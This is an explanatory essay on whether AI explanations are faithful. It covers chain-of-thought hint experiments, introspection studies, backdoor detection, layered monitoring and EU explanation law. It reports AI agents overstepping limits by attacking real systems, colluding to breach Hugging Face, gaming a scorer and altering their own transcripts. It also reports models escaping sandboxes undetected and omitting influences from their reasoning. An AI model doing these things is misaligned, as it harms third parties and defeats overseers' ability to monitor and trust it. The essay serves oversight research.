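Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) includes an example of a model explaining its reasoning incorrectly. Claude Haiku 3.5 correctly added 36 and 59. When asked how, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

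### What training rewards

Anthropic suggests that the model learnt to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its activations without any such guide. Imitating explanations teaches a model what a good explanation sounds like. A model can even explain an answer it never gave. When Dhaini and colleagues needed explanations for questions their models had got wrong, they gave each model the right answer and had it explain that answer.

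Models that write out a chain of thought are often trained with rewards for a correct final answer. This favours any text that leads to correct answers, even if it omits some of what influenced them. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave information out mainly because mentioning it has no benefit. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, raise the possibility that training on human approval also teaches models to disguise reasoning that people would mark down.

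A model can report on its internal states without examining them, by imitating the many people who describe their thoughts in its training text. Later training may teach it to deny having thoughts.

### The hint experiment

The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
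3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 30 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 12 of those cases. Its acknowledgement rate is 12 ÷ 30 = 40%. But models sometimes change their answers without any hint. If three of the 30 switches would have happened anyway, the hint caused 27, and the rate is 12 ÷ 27 = 44%.

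*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for testing whether models' explanations include what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. The study predates current models, which developers train to reason at length.

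Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Rewarding correct answers in training raised these rates a little before they levelled off. A model trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

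### The measurements of 2026

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied little with a model's size but greatly with the type of hint.

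| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models' explanations mentioned hints that looked like cheating more often than hints that applied social pressure. This helps an overseer looking for cheating more than a user who wants to know whether the model is just agreeing with an expert.

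DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had reported. Young gives three possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge that assessed the chains of thought used a broader definition. The choice of judge does affect such scores. In a companion study, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

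*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 again seemed far more faithful than in 2025 when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. But its faithfulness rate fell close to the original figure when the same transcripts were judged by Claude 3 Opus, a model from the time of the original study. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to the change of judge.

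The project tested 30 models, partly to check statements in Anthropic's system cards that recent Claude models hardly use such hints any more. Every model still followed some hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mentioned doing so. But OpenAI shows only a summary of the chain of thought, as Google and Anthropic do for their newest models, so the models may have mentioned hints that the summaries left out.

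People who read only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but left it out of the final answer. In another 11.8%, it did not acknowledge the hint in either.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) objects that omitting a hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful. A model's computation runs largely in parallel, so any step-by-step account has to leave things out. Models also mentioned hints much more often when the researchers allowed them more computation, up to 90% of the time in some settings. This is a good reason not to dismiss the rest of a chain of thought that omits a hint, but it doesn't help an overseer much if the hint was what they needed to know about.

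### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Hints test whether a chain of thought leaves out a known influence. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the text at all, by changing the text in four ways:

- They cut it short and had the model answer from what was left.
- They inserted a mistake and had the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole text with dots.
- They reworded the beginning and had the model continue.

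In one question, 30% of people in an invented country own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of people own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. The answer clearly depended on the written calculation.

Cutting the model's reasoning short changed fewer than 10% of its answers to school science questions, but more than 60% of its answers to algebra problems. The model could answer 96% of the easier science questions without written reasoning, compared with 28% of the algebra problems, so it probably relied on the text where it needed to. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, which suggests that extra computing time alone does not explain why reasoning helps. Rewording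 the reasoning made little difference, so the model was probably not hiding information in its choice of words.

On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning. All these models are now old. Even for newer models, the tests can show only that the answer depends on the text. A model could follow every written step and still omit the hint that led it to the first step.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

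A model can use a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything down, so its chain of thought may omit the hint simply because the model didn't need to write about it. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) reports that Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that chains of thought are more faithful when a model needs them for the task.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this with harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers chose maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, and added a clue that gave away the answer. One clue was an email exchange containing a riddle in which someone bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left, so the pasta was originally 11 inches long. A reply explains that adding 4 to this length gives the target answer, 15.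 A model that answers 15 has almost certainly used the clue.

METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning. In at most three runs, the model neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. A model passed if it showed the steps, even if it lied about where they came from. For example, a model given the clue "7 + 8 * 2" might claim that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2 and then add 7. The models were still unreliable by the stricter standard of admitting to the clue.

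The researchers also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs in which the first model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it had not. It did almost as well when the clue was so easy that the first model did not need to write about it. Even an unfaithful chain of thought can therefore reveal what a model did.

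This is the strongest argument for reading chains of thought, and newer work partly supports it. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families and found that they often followed simple hints without admitting it. When a hint required computation, they chose the hinted answer little more often than without the hint.

The argument has limits. METR used an unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues, and that prompt could also have made them mention the clues more often. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes that a model's need to write out its reasoning is a sufficient safeguard. Fewer tasks are also likely to need written reasoning as models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 get better at solving problems in their activations.

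### Reports on internal states

To check a model's report on its internal state, a researcher has to know what that state is. In an October 2025 study for Anthropic, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey met this requirement by inserting a known concept into the model's activations. He took the difference between the activations for text in capital letters and those for a comparison text, then added it to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

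When a concept was added at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected it about 20% of the time. When nothing had been added, none of the released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials. At these rates, in 50 trials with an added concept and 50 without, a model would correctly report a concept 10 times and deny one 90 times, 40 of them wrongly. A report is therefore strong evidence that a concept was added, but a denial is almost no evidence that none was.

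In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's answer. The model later called it an accident. But when he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, the model said it had intended the word. Its account of its intentions therefore depended on its internal state, as a genuine report should. The experiment also shows that someone who can alter that state can make the model sincerely report an intention it never had.

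*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied the same ability in models with public weights. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. After that training, it made no false claims. When the researchers removed its tendency to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose only to 7.3%. Many of its denials therefore seem to come from training rather than from an inability to detect anything.

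Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could notice that something was unusual without reliably identifying it, and sometimes made up a concept. An artificially added concept is also very different from the states that overseers care about, such as a model's reason for deleting a file. Nobody has a known example of such a reason to check the model's report against.

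### Training a model to explain itself

If ordinary training doesn't reward faithful explanations, developers could reward them directly, as long as they can check which explanations are faithful. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked explanations against the results of experiments on the model. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, removed the hint, and recorded whether and how the answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the result. In a second task, they replaced some of the model's activations with those from a different sentence, for example one about Rome instead of Paris, and trained a copy to predict the new output.

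The table shows how often each model predicted the result exactly.

| Experiment on Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a hint | 8.9% | 58.1% | 83.4% |
| Replacing activations | 5.0% | 54.1% | 64.0% |

Training made a large difference. Qwen3-8B also learnt to explain itself better than Llama-3.1-8B learnt to explain it, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that a model has special access to its own workings. A third task, in which models learnt to describe which texts activate a given pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B, complicates this. The older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse at describing Llama-3.1-8B's full activations, so having similar activations seems to matter more than being the same model.

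The results are promising because the researchers checked the explanations against experiments instead of asking people whether they sounded right. But the trained models only answered narrow questions in a fixed format, and anyone could answer the same questions by running the experiment. The models also learn any errors in the methods used to produce their training answers. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

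### When unfaithful reasons reveal tampering

An attacker can plant a *backdoor* in a classifier by altering its training data, as Casper and colleagues did in their debugging tests. A hidden trigger in the input then makes the classifier give a label the attacker chose. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) looked for signs of a backdoor in the short reasons that language models can give for their labels.

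Suppose someone adds a trigger to the review "The plot drags and the acting is wooden", and the classifier labels it positive. It might give the reason "an enjoyable, well-made film". This need not mention the trigger, so it can be a poor account of what caused the label. But none of its main words appear in the review, and this is what the auditor measures:

drift = 1 − the larger of (share of the reason's main words found in the input) and (similarity of the reason to the closest clause of the input)

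If the classifier had called the review negative because "the plot drags and the acting is poor", three of the four main words would appear in the review and the drift would be at most 0.25. The auditor calculates the drift for 256 clean examples, sets a threshold that about 5% of them exceed, and sends anything above it for inspection. This test requires no access to the model's internals or knowledge of the trigger.

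Liu and Zou tried four kinds of attack on two models and five datasets. Before the check, at least 98.7% of the triggered inputs received the attacker's label. After it, fewer than 10% got through in 39 of the 40 combinations, and the check wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs. In the other combination, which involved news articles, about half got through.

The attackers in these tests had changed only the labels. In a further test on news articles, Liu and Zou also trained one of the models to give reasons that fitted the input. The check then missed 69% to 92% of the triggered articles, even with false alarms allowed on 10% of clean inputs. A more elaborate version, which tested whether the text the model quoted as evidence supported its label, still missed 46% to 63%.

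## What do explanations add to the oversight of systems in use?

Tests before release do not reveal everything a system will do, so overseers also have to watch it in use. Their jobs include noticing harmful behaviour in time to stop it and finding out afterwards why it happened. A rough warning can be enough for a monitor, who may have only seconds to stop an agent. Investigators may have weeks, but they have to explain the behaviour well enough for developers to decide what to change.

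Both jobs are easier if the system has high *monitorability*. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which overseers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A system can be monitorable without explaining itself faithfully. In METR's experiments with maths problems, for example, a second model could nearly always detect that the first had used a clue, even from an unfaithful chain of thought.

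### Actions, reasoning and activations

Other AI models now do most of the monitoring of AI agents. Typically, according to UK AISI, one model reviews another's actions and the text it uses to plan them, alongside traditional security monitoring.

Suppose an agent whose job is to free up disk space deletes a log file. The deletion is routine if the log is old, but a cover-up if the log recorded the agent's own mistake. A monitor that reads only the agent's *actions* gets the same command in both cases. The agent's *written reasoning* might explain why it deleted the file. Its *activations* might distinguish the two cases even if it writes nothing, but only if researchers already know what to look for.

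Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and compared these sources of evidence in *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI. In a summary of the report, Taylor describes the chain of thought as the most informative source at present. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum of oversight, and it works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Methods that read activations are a promising fallback, but they are not mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

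Experiments support the first of these judgements. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that read only actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, so a developer can make monitoring easier by using the smaller model, although it needs more computation to do the same work.

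*Monitoring Monitorability* also tested weak monitors on strong agents, which is a realistic case because overseers may trust the newest model least. It reports that a weak monitor improved when it could use more computation on each case, and improved faster if it could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's answers also helped.

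Activations are most useful to a monitor when someone has already identified a pattern worth detecting. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. A probe needs little computation, but its score is barely an explanation, because it can alert an overseer to probable cheating without showing how the agent cheated or what it was trying to achieve.

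### Monitoring in layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that monitored the company's internal use of its models in October 2026. The system combines several kinds of evidence, starting with bare scores and moving towards evidence that a person can act on. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, layer 1 is a reviewer model, layer 2 is an agent that investigates, and layer 3 is an automated investigation, after which people respond.

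An invented example shows why layers help. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A probe flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. A reviewer with the same error rates then checks only the flagged actions.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 9,999 |
| Flagged by the reviewer too | 81 | 100 |

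People now have 181 cases to look at instead of a million, and almost half of them are harmful. But the system misses 19 harmful actions, because a person only sees an action if both layers flag it. If the reviewer instead checked everything, and either layer could raise the alarm, the system would catch 99 of the 100 harmful actions (1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99), but it would also raise almost 20,000 false alarms.

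Both calculations assume that the layers make mistakes independently. If the reviewer misses exactly the same actions as the probe, using both to raise alarms still catches only 90. Taylor therefore wants researchers to find out which monitoring methods are likely to fail together. A probe and a reviewer that use different evidence are probably a better pair than two reviewers that read the same chain of thought.

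OpenAI had earlier used a monitor that read whole conversations, including reasoning and tool use. According to LLMBase, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own attempts to provoke bad behaviour. None reached the highest level, reserved for sophisticated misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every conversation that employees had reported through formal channels, and some they had not reported.

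This is encouraging, but it is a fairly easy test because employees report only what they notice. It doesn't show how much the employees and the monitor both missed. OpenAI now also tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where the testers know what the monitoring should find.

Some of Anthropic's production monitors instead use tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems right, because NLAs sometimes invent details. When such a tool backs up other monitors, an invented detail wastes a reviewer's time, while a correct one may reveal something that the model never wrote down. The tool's omissions would matter much more if it were the main defence.

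### Why readable reasoning may not last

The best evidence available to monitors, the reasoning that AI systems write out, may also be the easiest to lose. Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that systems that think in human language offer a unique opportunity, because overseers can check their reasoning for an intention to misbehave. They acknowledge that this will miss some misbehaviour, as does every other known method of oversight. Their main worry is that the opportunity is fragile, so they ask developers to consider how each design decision might affect it. The paper had authors from OpenAI and other organisations, and Geoffrey Hinton was among the experts who endorsed it.

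Training pressure can make a model's written reasoning less informative about what the model is doing. One remedy would be never to train on the reasoning itself, but that could rule out useful training methods. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of *process supervision*, which rewards a model for good steps as well as good answers. Process supervision might make models safer, but it may require training on the chain of thought. The brief accepts that future research could favour it even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

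Taylor's summary recommends a compromise in which developers keep the most informative and fragile sources out of training and use them as an independent check on whatever they do train. The same precaution protects any measure of explanation quality from Goodhart's law.

Reasoning could also become unreadable for reasons unrelated to how developers reward it. Today's systems store memories and exchange messages as text, but future ones might store memories as lists of numbers or keep changing their weights while in use. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether models that reason without text will replace current ones. The report identifies more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. Each is uncertain, but the report expects oversight to decline unless developers act. It also recommends that developers state which properties of a model a safety argument depends on, because otherwise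 the argument may stop being valid without anyone noticing.

### What AISI measured in December 2026

AISI has since looked for signs of this decline in the models it tests before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the main results.

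One test measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model tested. In another test, researchers told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave out such content without being told to.

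The third test placed models in a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, and had them try to escape. The monitor read only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model AISI tested, which it identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

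The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If the model made an attempt in all the other runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs (0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16). AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Because the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, the result shows that the minimum oversight provided by monitoring actions has weakened. It doesn't show how much a monitor with access to the reasoning would have caught.

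The maths result measures ability and does not show that Astra hides anything. Being able to solve a 40-minute problem in its activations also does not mean that a model can plan a long attack entirely there. Agents in real incidents have worked for many hours and written a great deal along the way. But a motive takes much less reasoning to work out than a plan, so a model might write down every step it takes and still leave out why. An overseer would need to know why in order to interpret a deleted log file.

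Lindsey cites the companies' own findings on the two models, which agree with AISI's that both are harder to monitor through their written reasoning than their predecessors. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. A model that misbehaves less often needs less monitoring, but part of the evidence for its good behaviour comes from monitoring, and that evidence is weaker if the model is harder to monitor. AISI still considers monitoring useful, according to 凤凰网科技, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

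### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

Investigators have more time than monitors, and they can experiment on the model after an incident. Anthropic's inquiry into its own incidents shows how this can improve oversight.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been looking for secret information in fictional hacking exercises. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In their chains of thought, they regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise.

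Two months later Anthropic published a longer assessment that also covered a fourth incident. It conceded that its first account had relied too heavily on the models' statements about what they believed. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The investigators wanted to know whether the model had done this because it thought nothing was real, or would have done it anyway.

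They collected several kinds of evidence.

- *Written reasoning.* Mythos 5 repeatedly described its environment as simulated. But several times, when it came across signs that the internet was real, it noted that its next step would work either way.
- *Reruns.* The investigators restarted the model from points in the transcript after editing the evidence in front of it. Clearer signs of reality made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but made no meaningful difference to its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
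- *Fresh readings.* Other copies of Mythos 5 saw the output of each tool without the earlier context. They were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system.
- *Follow-up questions.* The model's answers were inconsistent. It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.
- *Activations.* Interpretability methods "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than it.

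Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless in pursuing its task and had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify carrying on. AISI had found similar reasoning in the same model when it investigated the incident in its own testing.

The reruns are the best evidence here. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks less common, and it didn't. The belief still mattered, because the model did stop when it was certain the internet was real. It seems to have carried on for as long as it had any excuse to. The activations support this conclusion, but Anthropic would probably have reached it without them.

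The investigation was most useful for distinguishing between incidents that looked alike. Claude Opus 4.7 had also attacked a real company, but it recognised in its reasoning that the company was real. It assumed that the attack was allowed because the company shared its name with the fictional target. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Stating clearly which systems were off limits might therefore have prevented that incident. For Mythos 5, only conclusive evidence that the targets were real had much effect.

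A third model, which Anthropic has not released, stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the internet was real. In reruns the model usually continued, which suggests that stopping was partly luck. Someone who had read only the original transcript would have had a better opinion of the model than the reruns support.

Anthropic searched its training data but found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. It also recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test cannot show what they would do on the real internet. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

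### When the explanation misleads the monitor

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Monitors that can block an agent as it works caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The classifiers that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 to stop cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. But new monitors that read the chain of thought after the event would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and to find no real harm.

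People make a similar mistake when they accept wrong advice because it comes with a fluent explanation. The chain of thought is supposed to help a monitor interpret an action, but in this case it gave the monitor a reason to excuse one. OpenAI's experiments found that reading the reasoning still improves monitoring on average. A sensible monitor would check the stated reason against the actions, and would still flag suspicious actions even if the reason sounded plausible.

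### Why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face

Explanations can also correct an early account of why an AI system acted as it did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The Decoder, citing OpenAI's early account, reported that the agents did so to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. After six days at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

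About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and were already confident that the tasks couldn't be done. They mainly wanted information from Hugging Face about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

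This changes what a developer should do. Better protection for the benchmark's answers would have left the main motive in place, but removing the impossible tasks or keeping the agents properly apart might have weakened it.

The investigators could see these motives because the agents wrote about them openly. But the agents had also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained such changes. The changes were small, and in the reasoning the investigators saw, the agents meant to fool the scorer, never people. The agents showed no interest in altering their chains of thought. Even so, investigators can no longer assume that a transcript accurately records what an agent did, and they need logs that the agent cannot access.

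### Who has time to read the explanations?

Agents produce far more text than overseers can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators had to deal with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and 1.2 million fragments of files from the message board. They gave much of the reading to AI models, at a cost of roughly $400,000. At the end, they still had doubts about whether those models had reported accurately on what the agents did.

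Anthropic's search for further incidents was larger still, covering about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years. Anthropic had given an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts to an AI agent to disclose the incidents quickly, and that search missed the set containing the fourth incident.

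AI reviewers also create work for people. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only 40% of the alarms were real. If reward hacking were ten times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, there would be about 200 real catches for every 3,000 false alarms, and only about 6% of the alarms would be real. People who find that most alarms are false may well stop checking them closely.

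A good explanation could reduce this burden. If an alarm comes with the exact command and the passage of reasoning that triggered it, a reviewer can check it quickly, as people could with a highlighted path through a maze. A fluent summary of why the agent seems suspicious helps less, because it adds to the reading and contains less that the reviewer can check.

Reviewers' skill is as scarce as their time. Someone who reviews an attack on a computer system must know which steps are normal in a security exercise. Specialists from METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, and they relied on help from OpenAI's staff. The pace of new models and the price of computation already put pressure on testers who might do such work, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Experiments with decision aids give another reason for caution, because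 people added least where the AI was better than they were at the task.

Even a clear sign of a problem is useless if nobody acts on it. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that OpenAI missed several chances to spot what its agents were doing. In late May, more than a month before the attack, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. Following this up required someone with the time and authority to do it, but did not require a better account of the agent's reasoning.

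Since these incidents, organisations have begun to make such follow-up more routine. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and added real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its testing. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will investigate and disclose such behaviour, and came with six reports of cases from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which explanations to publish.

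## What do laws and regulators expect explanations to achieve?

Some laws require companies to explain how their AI systems behave. These explanations are mainly meant to let people contest decisions, such as a refused loan, let staff supervise the systems they operate, and let authorities check that companies are obeying the law.

These purposes require different information. An applicant who learns that a missed payment counted against her may be able to prove that she paid on time. A loan officer needs to know when the system's scores are unreliable. An inspector needs records to compare with the system itself, since a company under investigation has reason to describe its system favourably.

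### Does EU data protection law contain a right to explanation?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows such decisions when a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

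None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only recital 71 does, and it is part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but does not create rights by itself. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a full right to explanation or only a very limited right to be informed. Sandra Wachter and colleagues defended the narrower reading in 2017. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) finds an implicit right to explanation in the right to challenge a decision, because the right to challenge would mean little to someone who did not know the reasons for the decision.

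Many scholars also doubted that such a right would have much effect. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the rules cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that an earlier EU provision on automated decisions had rarely been applied. A bank might escape the rules by having an employee approve each loan refusal. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

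### The refused phone contract

The CJEU settled much of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency. When she asked for the reasons, the agency sent her a score that contradicted the refusal by indicating very good credit, and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

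An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the agency provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The customer went back to court, where an expert set out what the agency should disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

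The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this list, she could have checked whether the agency had used the formula it described.

The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", briefly and in plain language. It cannot refuse because the system is complicated, and it cannot just send a complex formula or a list of every step of the calculation, which most people would not understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it had sent the customer differed from the one behind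 the refusal.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so an explanation that is merely plausible is not enough. The ruling does less to help people find out whether an explanation is faithful, because the Court did not adopt the expert's list and a short explanation in plain language usually leaves out the information needed to check it.

The agency had also argued that further details were a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal one. The Court ruled that a country cannot decide in advance whether to deny access in every such case. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data. The Court required this step so that someone independent could balance the two sides'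 interests, not to check the explanation, but a judge who has both the formula and the explanation is well placed to notice if they do not match.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the EU's right to explanation "now has content", but India's data protection law includes no such right.

### Supervision and explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR protects people whose data a company uses. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates AI systems, and most of its requirements concern those it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act calls the company that develops a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

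The European Commission's *Article 13* is mainly about supervision. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. Providers must also describe features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such features might therefore comply without explaining any individual output.

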